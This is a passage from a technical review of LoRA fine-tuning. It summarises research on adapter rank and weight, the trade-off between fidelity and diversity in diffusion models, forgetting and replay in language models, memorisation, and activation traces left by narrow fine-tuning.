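| Training scale, α/r | During training | Multiplies BA, which affects how fast the adapter learns |
| Adapter weight, s | At generation | Multiplies the finished change |

The notation is also confusing, because *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) uses α for the number in the training scale, whereas *FouRA* uses it for the adapter weight.

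Yeh and colleagues show that changing the training scale is equivalent to changing the adapter's starting values and learning rate. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes α as roughly a learning-rate control under the Adam optimiser. Raising the rank r without changing α therefore also lowers the effective learning rate. With α = 4, for example, the training scale α/r is 0.5 at rank 8 and 0.125 at rank 32.

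### Higher ranks and longer training

Rank also affects forgetting in language models. The image experiments mainly measure how well outputs match the subject and the prompt, but Yeh and colleagues also measured diversity. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,706 pictures of characters, scenes, toys and styles, using 26 configurations with three random seeds each. They saved three checkpoints per run, 234 in total, and used the Vendi score to measure diversity for a single prompt.

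Enlarging the adapter while keeping α/r the same had an effect that resembled a higher learning rate or longer training. The pictures usually matched the subject more closely but varied less. For scenes and toys, which had only 4 to 12 images per class, long training also worsened the match. With α fixed at 1, enlarging the adapter could have the opposite effect, as expected if the training scale was falling at the same time.

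They also ranked several fine-tuning methods, with 5 as the best score. LoHa and LoKr are variants of LoRA that build the weight change from other matrix products.

| Method | Fidelity to the subject | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 5 | 1 |
| LoKr | 4 | 2 |
| LoRA | 3 | 3 |
| LoHa | 2 | 4 |
| Full fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 1 | 5 |

The order of the methods by diversity is exactly the reverse of their order by fidelity, and full fine-tuning comes first or last depending on its learning rate. Adapter rank explains little of this order. LoHa multiplies two rank-4 products entry by entry, so its weight change can have a rank of up to 16, compared with 8 for a LoRA adapter of about the same size. Yet LoHa's outputs matched the subject less closely and varied more. Yeh and colleagues call the order tentative and report many exceptions, but it suggests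 that the methods differ mostly in how they trade fidelity for diversity.

More recently, *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (Khazrak, Nejad and colleagues, 2026) varied adapter rank while holding the other settings fixed. It trained adapters on the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10 and measured FID (lower is better).

| Rank | FID after 10 passes through the data | FID after 20 passes |
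|---|---|---|
| 2 | 131.4 | not tested |
| 4 | 124.1 | 130.9 |
| 8 | 124.2 | 132.3 |
| 16 | 132.3 | 131.4 |
| 32 | 131.6 | not tested |

They recommend small to moderate ranks when the training budget is fixed, but the evidence is thin. Doubling the training made ranks 4 and 8 worse and shrank the gap between the best and worst of the three ranks from about 8 points to 1.4. The table gives one figure per rank with no error margins, so the original gap could be noise. A second, smaller network also did best at rank 4, but its FID was above 380.

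Khazrak and colleagues say that the pictures looked undertrained and that the FID values are only useful for comparing ranks. They computed each value from just 2,000 generated images. They kept the learning rate the same throughout, so a high rank that needed different settings would score poorly. The main limitation is that the experiment has no separate measure of diversity and uses CIFAR-10, a broad collection of ten classes, so it can't show whether a lower rank preserves variety on a narrow dataset.

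*FouRA* offers a theoretical reason to expect an intermediate rank to work best, but it concerns error on unseen data, not diversity. The paper's upper limit on that error is the training error plus a term that grows with the share of the rank in use and shrinks as the number of training images rises. If the rank is too low, the training error is large because the adapter fits the data badly. When the whole rank is in use, as in ordinary LoRA, the second term becomes almost unlimited under the paper's assumptions, so the limit is too loose to indicate the actual error.

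### Less capacity at the noisiest steps

The same rank may do more harm at some denoising steps than at others. *T-LoRA* (Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training LoRA adapters for SDXL on only part of the noise range, which diffusion models usually number from 0 (a clean picture) to 1,000 (pure noise).

- Adapters trained only on levels 800 to 1,000 quickly memorised the pose and background of the training picture.
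- Training on levels 500 to 800 gave richer scenes and good detail but lost the subject's overall shape, so that a boot came out too short.
- Training on levels 0 to 500 gave the best match to the prompt, but the subject lost both its shape and its details.

The noisiest steps therefore cause much of the overfitting, but leaving them out makes the subject unrecognisable. T-LoRA keeps them and gives them less capacity. At noise level t, it uses only the first r(t) of the adapter's r components:

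r(t) = ⌊(r − r_min)(1000 − t)/1000⌋ + r_min

With r = 64 and r_min = 32, the adapter uses 32 components at pure noise, 48 halfway and all 64 at the end. Soboleva and colleagues found that half the full rank was a good minimum, and that a minimum of a quarter gave more flexible pictures but often failed to reproduce the subject.

Switching off some components has little effect if the remaining ones duplicate them, and the SDXL adapters used far fewer independent directions than their rank allowed. T-LoRA therefore initialises the components to be orthogonal. It subtracts their initial product from the base weights so that training still starts exactly from the base model.

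The researchers trained adapters for 25 subjects, each from a single photograph. Both scores in the table are similarities, so higher is better.

| Rank | LoRA: subject match | LoRA: prompt match | T-LoRA: subject match | T-LoRA: prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.890 | 0.250 | 0.899 | 0.255 |
| 8 | 0.897 | 0.249 | 0.897 | 0.260 |
| 16 | 0.900 | 0.243 | 0.897 | 0.260 |
| 32 | 0.901 | 0.238 | 0.899 | 0.259 |
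| 64 | 0.901 | 0.232 | 0.900 | 0.256 |

Raising the rank of ordinary LoRA from 16 to 64 barely improved the subject match, while the prompt match kept falling. T-LoRA largely prevented that fall. At rank 64, T-LoRA trained on one photograph had a higher prompt match than LoRA trained on three (0.256 against 0.251). On FLUX, at the same rank, it raised the prompt match from 0.247 to 0.280.

In a user study, people preferred T-LoRA's pictures to LoRA's overall 67% of the time, but they chose LoRA 61% of the time when asked which picture showed the subject more accurately. T-LoRA therefore loses some fidelity, which is barely visible in the similarity scores. The experiments also don't measure how much pictures for the same prompt differ. A better prompt match lets the subject appear in more settings, which is variety across prompts. The example pictures suggest more varied poses as well, but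 no score confirms this.

FouRA also varies the adapter's capacity during generation, with a gate that learns which components to switch off for each input. Its gate kept more components active at the noisy steps, the opposite of T-LoRA's schedule. The two results may be compatible, because the gate learns from the training loss, which falls when the model fits the layout of the training pictures. T-LoRA is designed to suppress that fitting.

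Later methods adjust capacity in other ways, but their tests provide little evidence about diversity. *NaRA* (2026) lets the adapter change continuously with the noise level, and it beat plain LoRA on subject similarity and FID with SDXL. However, the two methods scored only 0.05 and 0.06 on DINO, one of the two similarity measures, while the original DreamBooth experiments reached about 0.7. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) learns a separate rank for each layer, and this improved the prompt match over a uniform rank for all six subjects tested.

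### What the adapter weight changes

A user who already has an adapter can't change its rank schedule but can change the adapter weight, s. As s goes from 0 to 1, the weights of each layer, W₀ + s·BA, move in a straight line from the base model to the trained model, so at s = 0.5 every weight lies halfway between the two. At s = 1.3, every weight is 30% further from its base value than it was at the end of training, at a value that was never tested during training.

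The pictures needn't change in the same proportions, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it. Suppose a signal passes through ten layers that each multiply it by 1 in the base model and by 1.2 in the tuned model. The base output is 1 and the tuned output is 6.2. At s = 0.5 each layer multiplies by 1.1, and the output is 2.6, which is 31% of the way from the base output to the tuned output. At s = 1.5 the output is 13.8, and the change from the base output is about two and a half times as large as at s = 1. A real network also contains nonlinear functions, and a diffusion model runs the network many times on its own earlier output.

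The response can even change direction. *DART* (2026) applied adapters made for one video model to faster models that generate video in only a few steps. A score for how much of the adapter's function survived was 0.07 at s = 0.25, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.12 at 0.75 and −0.46 at 1. This is harder than normal use because the adapters ran on models they had not been trained with.

Intermediate values of s work because the base model and the fully adapted model are closely related. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) reports that blending the weights of two separately pre-trained language models produced models that failed at basic language tasks. It attributes the success of blending fine-tuned models to their shared starting point and the small differences between their weights. LoRA has that shared starting point as long as the user applies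 the adapter to the base model it was trained on.

### A lower weight as a penalty on change

Lowering s resembles a method from the previous experiments, in which developers penalise the model during training for moving away from its base weights. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, make the connection exact under certain assumptions. They write θ₀ for the base weights and θ* for the trained weights, and assume that θ* minimises the loss f. Near θ*, they approximate the loss by a bowl:

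f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + (θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)

The matrix H describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. They then add a penalty of strength k for distance from the base weights, measured with the same H:

f(θ) + k(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀)

At the minimum of this sum the gradient is zero:

H(θ − θ*) + kH(θ − θ₀) = 0, which gives θ = θ₀ + (θ* − θ₀)/(1 + k)

The difference θ* − θ₀ is the change the adapter makes, so the solution is the same adapter with weight s = 1/(1 + k). A weight of 0.8 corresponds to a penalty strength of k = 0.25, and a weight of 0.5 to k = 1. A weight above 1 would need a negative k, which would reward moving away from the base model.

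The same approximation suggests why a small reduction in s might raise the loss only slightly. Using weight s undoes a fraction (1 − s)² of the reduction in loss from training, which is 4% at s = 0.8 and 25% at s = 0.5.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Training has to reach a minimum, but people who fine-tune on a few pictures often stop early to avoid copying. The bowl shape also has to hold all the way back to the base weights. Jena and colleagues describe the penalty as an L2 penalty (one on squared distance), but their proof uses distance weighted by H, which behaves differently.

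Suppose the loss curves steeply in one direction (curvature 10) and gently in another (curvature 0.1). A plain L2 penalty of strength 1 would keep 91% of the change in the steep direction and 9% in the shallow one, so it would mostly discard changes that did little for the new task. Setting the adapter weight s to 0.5 halves the change in both directions, which removes useful and incidental changes alike.

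### Acting on some denoising steps only

Jena and colleagues studied models trained to maximise a score that predicts which pictures people like. They prove that, without any restraint, the best model under such an objective generates only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. Lowering the adapter weight s is a convenient restraint because it needs no retraining. Penalising the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' outputs needs a new training run for each penalty strength, and each run took four hours on eight large GPUs.

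They object to lowering s because it weakens the adapter equally at every denoising step. The early steps determine the overall composition, and the later ones fill in detail. A user who wants the base model's range of compositions with the tuned model's finish would need a weak adapter at first and a strong one at the end. A uniformly low s increases variety but loses some of that finish.

Their remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance, runs the two models side by side and mixes their predictions:

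prediction = γ(t)·base + (1 − γ(t))·tuned

The number γ(t) falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the last step. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, this schedule gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than either lowering s or penalising output differences. Lowering s gave nearly as good an FID but low recall, especially on SDXL. Thirty-six participants rated the method's pictures as more diverse and of higher quality than those of the unrestrained model, but the study did not include a model with a lower s.

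These diversity scores measure how much of the base model's variety remains, not how well the outputs match a target distribution, and none of the experiments used a narrow dataset. But the argument about early steps fits Soboleva and colleagues' finding that adapters memorise pose and background at the highest noise levels, so the method is reasonable to try with style and subject adapters.

### AutoLoRA

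Kasymov, Sendera and colleagues (2024), in *AutoLoRA*, also combine the predictions of the two models, but with a constant factor g:

prediction = base + g·(tuned − base)

At g = 1, AutoLoRA's prediction is the same as the tuned model's. At the default, g = 1.5, it is 1.5 times the tuned prediction minus half the base prediction. AutoLoRA therefore pushes its prediction away from the base model's, whereas Annealed Importance Guidance pulls it towards the base model's. This seems at odds with AutoLoRA's stated aim of recovering the base model's variety. The idea comes from AutoGuidance, an earlier technique that steers a model by contrasting it with a less-trained version of itself.

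AutoLoRA also applies classifier-free guidance to each model. In this standard procedure, the network predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Kasymov and colleagues tested popular pixel-art adapters on 30 prompts, with 16 pictures per prompt. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between pictures made from the same prompt, and used a vision-language model to score prompt and style match from 0 to 5.

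| Base model and method | Diversity | Prompt match | Style match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, standard guidance | 0.136 | 3.99 | 4.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, AutoLoRA | 0.197 | 3.73 | 4.02 |
| SDXL, standard guidance | 0.159 | 3.85 | 4.14 |
| SDXL, AutoLoRA | 0.170 | 3.76 | 4.15 |

AutoLoRA raised diversity by 7% on SDXL and by 45% on Stable Diffusion 3, where the images matched the prompt and style somewhat less well. In a separate test with a character adapter, it never raised diversity by more than 0.005, and without classifier-free guidance it lowered diversity at all twelve adapter weights tested. It raised the character score instead, as one would expect from a method that exaggerates the adapter's effect. AutoLoRA also doubles the generation time, because the base and adapted models both have to run at each step.

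### Diversity at different adapter weights

Kasymov and colleagues also varied s directly in the character test. With an SDXL adapter for Disney princesses, they generated 512 pictures at each weight from the one-word prompt "Anna", the name of a character in *Frozen*. The base model doesn't draw her from that prompt. The table gives the results for the ordinary adapter with classifier-free guidance.

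| Adapter weight s | Diversity | Character score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.262 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.236 | 1.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.218 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.209 | 4.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.208 | 4.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.214 | 4.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.221 | 4.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.231 | 4.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.243 | 4.54 |
| 1.1 | 0.255 | 4.54 |
| 1.2 | 0.265 | 4.31 |
| 1.3 | 0.283 | 3.98 |

Up to s = 0.6, raising the weight increases the character score and reduces diversity, as expected. Beyond that, diversity rises again, and after 0.8 the character score declines. Every weight below 0.8 did worse on both measures than some weight of 0.8 or above, so turning this adapter down to 0.5 would have reduced both likeness and variety. However, some of the variety at high weights may come from distorted pictures or pictures of someone else, because embedding distance counts any difference between pictures as diversity.

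Classifier-free guidance had a larger effect than s. Without guidance, the character score did not exceed 0.7 at any weight. At s = 1, adding guidance raised the score from 0.69 to 4.54 and reduced diversity from 0.357 to 0.243.

*FouRA* reports a different pattern for two style adapters of rank 64, one trained on 90 paintings and the other on 54 pictures of objects in blue fire. The researchers generated 30 pictures for each of 21 or 30 prompts and measured LPIPS, which is multiplied by 100 here. Realistic Vision is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned for photographic pictures.

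| Style and base model | LoRA, s = 0.6 | LoRA, s = 0.8 | LoRA, s = 1 | FouRA, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 43.6 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 43.9 |
| Paintings, Realistic Vision | 39.2 | 37.8 | 38.3 | 44.2 |
| Blue fire, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 47.8 | 50.3 |
| Blue fire, Realistic Vision | 49.8 | 48.5 | 46.8 | 50.4 |

Here LoRA's diversity was lower at full adapter weight (s = 1) than at s = 0.6 in all four cases, but the fall exceeded the stated margins of 3 to 4 points only in the first row. FouRA, which learns its adapter on frequency-transformed features, was more diverse than LoRA in every comparison, and its diversity fell by less than 2 points between s = 0.6 and s = 1.

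The researchers attribute LoRA's low diversity to copying of the training pictures. They infer this from how similar the outputs are to each other, without comparing them with the training set. Copying is plausible with only ninety training pictures, but similarity among the outputs can't confirm it.

Pictures generated with LoRA also scored higher at lower adapter weights on a measure that combines style, prompt match and visual quality. For the paintings on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this score rose from 22.3 at s = 1 to 27.2 at s = 0.6. Because the score combines style with quality, it can't show how much of the painting style was lost.

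### No generally good weight

These experiments don't support any single value of s. Outputs were more varied at 0.6 than at 1 for the style adapters, but less varied for the character adapter. The studies used different adapters, prompts and diversity measures, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. On Realistic Vision, LoRA's paintings were least varied at 0.8, not at full weight, so the effect of s on diversity may also depend on the base model, although the difference between those two weights is well within the stated margins.

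The same weight also has a different effect from one adapter to another. *LoRAtorio* (2025) notes that adapters shared online differ drastically in the size of their effect, because their makers used different data and often undocumented settings. In its tests, a deliberately over-fitted adapter changed the base model's noise predictions two to three times as much as normal adapters did. At s = 0.5, such an adapter could have about as much influence as a normal one at full weight. Since changing s requires no retraining, a user can find a suitable value by generating outputs from the same prompts and seeds at several weights and scoring them for both likeness and variety.

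Varying the adapter weight by layer may also work better than using one weight for the whole network. *Selective Layer Restoration*, a method for language models described in *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), returns one continuous block of layers to its base weights and leaves the rest as trained. This is equivalent to setting LoRA's s to 0 in that block and 1 elsewhere. Across three model families, the method increased diversity while keeping quality high, and it usually did better than blending the base and tuned weights. Those models had gone through general post-training, so the best block could be different for an adapter trained on a narrow dataset.

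## What language models lose outside the narrow domain

After fine-tuning, a language model can show less knowledge than before, or start to write in the dataset's style, on prompts unlike those in the dataset. This can happen without any change in its loss on the dataset. Most research on preventing these effects concerns LoRA, which limits how the weights can change, and replay, which mixes general text into the fine-tuning data.

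### General ability after training on code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on programming and on mathematics. The programming data contained about 110,000 questions with answers. The team measured learning by the share of generated programs that passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems.

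To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's accuracy on three multiple-choice tests unrelated to code: HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday event), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Random guessing would average about 0.33. The table shows the model's average after training on code.

| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
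|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.653 | 0.648 | 0.652 | 0.646 | 0.609 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.652 | 0.651 | 0.632 | 0.580 | 0.510 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.655 | 0.659 | 0.631 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.595 | 0.579 | 0.512 | 0.446 | 0.414 |

After 16 passes, full fine-tuning had reduced the general ability score to 0.414, compared with 0.51 for LoRA at rank 64. Developers would normally stop earlier, so comparing the models at their best code scores is more useful. Full fine-tuning peaked at 0.497 on HumanEval after eight passes, and LoRA at rank 256 reached 0.498 after four. Their general scores at those points were 0.446 and 0.631, so LoRA matched full fine-tuning on code while losing much less general ability. Ranks 16 and 64 had lost little general ability after four passes, but they scored only 0.358 and 0.417 on code.

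LoRA's advantage disappeared in mathematics. After two passes through 395,000 problems, full fine-tuning scored 0.641 on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, and 0.599 on the general tests. LoRA at rank 256 had the same general score after four passes, but scored 0.625 on GSM8K. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

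They also trained on a much broader dataset of 326,000 examples that mixed conversation, science, mathematics and code. After four passes through this dataset, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.652 on the general tests, compared with 0.512 after four passes through the code data. The breadth of the data may not fully explain the difference, because the best learning rate for code was about ten times the rate they used for the broad dataset.

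Weight decay and attention dropout, two standard ways of preventing overfitting, did not reduce forgetting. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly towards zero at each step, and attention dropout randomly ignores some of the connections between tokens during training. Biderman and colleagues tried two strengths of each on the code data, and the models learned and forgot about as much as with plain full fine-tuning. The models trained with weight decay also got worse overall after eight passes through the data. Neither method pulls the weights towards their values in the base model, which may be why neither preserved the base model's knowledge.

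### When LoRA forgets as much or more

A model that learns less will usually forget less, so low forgetting alone doesn't show that LoRA is a better method. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods at equal accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks and measured how much its loss rose on text like its original training data. The model forgot less with LoRA on all six tasks, so LoRA's advantage there did not come from learning less.

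But the advantage depended on the settings. In runs on one task, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning when the learning rate was high, although accuracy on the task was nearly the same. Forgetting also got worse when the team fixed α, LoRA's scaling parameter, at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, also reports that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning.

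Shuttleworth and colleagues trace the forgetting to a particular kind of change in the weights. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into separate directions, called singular vectors, each with a strength, its singular value. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusts the directions that the base model already has. LoRA often adds strong new ones, which the team calls intruder dimensions. A direction y in the tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every direction xᵢ in the base matrix is below a threshold ε:

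maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

Across the runs with different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on general text was 0.97. To find out whether the intruders caused the forgetting, the team took the strongest one in each matrix after training and rescaled it:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)·σ·uvᵀ

Here ΔW is the change LoRA made, u and v are the intruder's left and right singular vectors, and σ is its strength. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. On a Llama-2-7B model tuned on mathematics at rank 256, setting λ to 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. As a control, the team weakened directions of similar strength from the base model, which increased forgetting. Rescaling intruders is more selective than lowering the adapter weight s, which weakens every part of the change equally.

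Intruder dimensions also accumulate when a developer trains a model on several tasks in turn. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks declined faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, a similar small model. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But the fully fine-tuned models ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. Since the LoRA models forgot almost nothing, they must have learned the tasks less well in the first place, which left them less accuracy to lose.

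*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning after both have learned about the same amount. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the answers to 191 questions and forgot 264 with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, it learned 193 and forgot 286. The two methods were also close on three other question sets. LoRA can protect general ability, but a developer can't assume it has without testing the model outside the fine-tuning domain.

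### Penalising changes to important weights

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) combines LoRA with the idea behind elastic weight consolidation, the penalty earlier researchers used on face generators. The method, LaLoRA, first runs a few batches of general questions through the model and uses the squared gradient of the loss to estimate how important each adapter weight is. During fine-tuning, a penalty of strength λ then keeps the important weights near their starting values. The adapter has no effect at those values, so the penalty keeps the model close to its base behaviour where changes would do the most damage.

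The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K at rank 16 and measured forgetting with the same three tests that Biderman and colleagues used. They chose one value of λ to preserve general ability and another to favour mathematics. The table also includes a version of the penalty that treats every adapter weight as equally important.

| Method | General questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a penalty | 60.9% | 24.8% |
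| LaLoRA, set to preserve general ability | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, set to favour mathematics | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Equal importance, set to preserve general ability | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Equal importance, set to favour mathematics | 63.3% | 24.8% |

Estimating the importance of weights made almost no difference with the settings that favour mathematics, but it mattered much more with the stronger penalties. Under those penalties, treating all weights equally preserved general ability best but lost 6.4 points in mathematics, while LaLoRA lost only 0.8. The standard deviations for mathematics ranged from 0.7 to 3.6 points, so the smaller differences in those scores could be noise.

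The test for forgetting favours the method, because Sliwa and colleagues estimated importance on questions from the same three datasets they used to measure general ability. However, when they estimated it from WinoGrande alone, and then from ARC alone, forgetting still fell on all three datasets. The protection therefore extends beyond the dataset used for the estimates, at least to similar multiple-choice questions.

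### Replay and how much of it a model needs

Replay works on the data instead of the weights. The developer mixes general text, ideally from the base model's original training data, into the narrow dataset. Prior preservation in image models is a close relative, but it uses samples that the base model generated. If a share p of the training examples is general text, the average loss becomes

(1 − p) · L(narrow) + p · L(general)

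A small p can have a large effect because the base model already predicts general text well. The second term therefore barely changes the weights at the start of fine-tuning. As the model forgets, its loss on general text rises, and the term counteracts the forgetting more strongly.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, carried out 1,500 full fine-tuning runs to find out how much replay is enough. They used five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and 12 kinds of text. The datasets contained between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and p ranged from 0 to 5%. In each run they took the model at the point where its loss on held-out text from the narrow domain was lowest, then measured its loss on general web text. The results fit the formula

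L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E

L₀ is the loss on general text before fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct tokens in the narrow dataset and N is the number of parameters in the model. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. The formula's average error was about half a per cent.

Only the middle term depends on replay. The table gives its approximate size, calculated from the published constants, for the smallest model after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens.

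| Fine-tuning text | No replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.76 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Scientific papers | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Books | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

E adds another 0.05 or 0.06 to the loss in each of these domains. Bethune and colleagues attribute this constant to the learning rate, which is higher during fine-tuning than at the end of pre-training, so the loss would rise slightly even if all the data were general text.

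They recommend 1% replay as a rule of thumb. By the formula, this removes about 96% of the middle term for mathematics problems but only half of it for Wikipedia. The rule still works reasonably well for Wikipedia because its text resembles the general data and causes little forgetting even without replay.

Larger models forget less. For mathematics problems, the middle term is about 13 times smaller in the 1.27-billion-parameter model than in the smallest one. More fine-tuning data increases forgetting, because the model trains for longer before its held-out loss stops falling. Ten times as many mathematics tokens would multiply the term by 2.8. The survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues suggest that collecting more examples can bring a model's variety closer to the target's, but the extra examples can also increase the damage outside the domain unless the developer adds replay.

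Replay at 1% uses little general text, about 600,000 tokens in one typical run. If the developer has far fewer tokens and repeats them many times, the model can overfit to them as well. The study's main limits are that its largest model is small by current standards and that it did not test LoRA.

Although replay takes up part of the training, Bethune and colleagues found that it hardly changed the lowest loss on the narrow domain and sometimes helped when fine-tuning data were scarce. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found clearer gains. They trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. With the best share of replay, the models reached a loss on the narrow domain that would otherwise have required up to 1.87 times as much data from that domain.

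Replay helped most when the narrow domain was absent from pre-training, and it no longer helped when the models had already seen three-quarters of the code data there. Kotha and Liang also tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, where replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. Meta has not released the data it used to train these models, so Kotha and Liang replayed similar public datasets instead. Most developers who fine-tune an open model would have to do the same.

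### Memorised text

LoRA also seems to reduce copying from the fine-tuning data. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* fine-tuned GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on scientific papers. The researchers generated 1,000 texts from each model with an empty prompt and ran a plagiarism detector on them. They also varied how often each paper appeared while keeping the dataset's total size constant. When each paper appeared 20 times, the rate of paraphrased copying exceeded 50% with full fine-tuning. With LoRA at rank 16, all forms of copying that the detector recognises stayed close to zero, regardless of model size or the number of repetitions.

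A less strict test gave the same ranking. The researchers measured the embedding similarity between each output and the closest training text, and treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of memorisation. Even with 20 repetitions, most outputs from the LoRA models scored around 0.4 to 0.5. In further tests on medical dialogues with a newer Llama model, a few outputs passed 0.8 when α was twice the rank and there was no dropout. Adding dropout to the adapter lowered the typical similarity with little loss of quality, although it had not reduced forgetting in the experiments on code.

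The comparison with full fine-tuning may exaggerate LoRA's advantage, because the paper gives a single learning rate for all its GPT-2 models. Biderman and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times higher than the best rate for full fine-tuning. At a shared rate, the fully fine-tuned models could have fitted their data much more closely than the LoRA models, and they did score highest on similarity to the reference texts.

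An empty prompt also gives only a minimum estimate of what a model has memorised, and the researchers say stronger extraction methods might recover more. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned English and Dutch models on questions and answers derived from literary works, then tested them on that corpus. Scores for exact wording and word overlap rose from near zero to near one. An automated judge typically rated the fine-tuned models' writing style and narrative voice as very similar or nearly identical to those of the source. Prompts close to the training data can therefore reveal copying on a scale that an empty prompt might miss.

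### The dataset's style on unrelated prompts

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of a narrow dataset in how a model processes unrelated text. They studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each one and its original on the same 10,000 web texts and recorded their activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then averaged the difference in activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens.

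Adding a multiple of this difference back into the tuned model as it answered ordinary requests made its replies resemble the fine-tuning data. With the difference added, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes began writing instructions for baking a cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

The models' ordinary replies revealed much less about the fine-tuning than their activations did. An AI agent that could only chat with the original and tuned models, using up to 50 prompts, worked out the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 39% of cases. With the activation results and five prompts, it succeeded in 91%. Even when the internal trace is strong, users may not notice the dataset's style in unrelated answers, though a modest intervention is enough to bring it out.

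Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake dataset is about cakes, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time, and nothing in the data teaches it when the topic is irrelevant. To test this explanation, they replaced one component of the tuned model's activations with the same component from the original model:

h = P·h(original) + (I − P)·h(tuned), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

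Here δ is the average difference in activations, P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged. This replacement raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. On unrelated web text it lowered the loss in a Qwen model and a Llama model, so the trace was making those two models' predictions worse outside the domain. In a Gemma model the loss on web text rose slightly, but replacing other components had a similar effect.

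Mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace. The team kept 40,000 documents on a single topic and added up to 80,000 web texts. Adding just 4,000 made a large difference, and with 80,000 the artificially pushed replies were close to normal in all three models. But the added text also weakened learning. The team measured how strongly the models treated invented facts from the documents as true, and this score fell as the share of web text rose. The Llama model lost its trace with only 4,000 web texts, but its learning also dropped the most.

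Even the 4,000 texts make up 9% of the mixture, far more than the 1% that Bethune and colleagues recommend. Preventing a rise in the average loss on general text may require less data than removing a tendency towards one topic. The two studies also used different models, so the gap between their figures is only a rough guide. Broad fine-tuning on chat data left little or no trace, which supports the explanation that the shared topic, rather than fine-tuning in general, is responsible.

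The instructions that accompany the training examples also affect how far a habit spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) fine-tuned models on several behaviours, one of which was to include the word "Goblin" in every answer. Every example in a run began with the same system message, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. The researchers then tested the models under other system messages. A behaviour tended to stay more closely tied to its training message when that message moved the model further from its default persona, as measured by the model's activations. Someone who wants to confine a style to one product might therefore train it under a distinctive system message instead of the default one.

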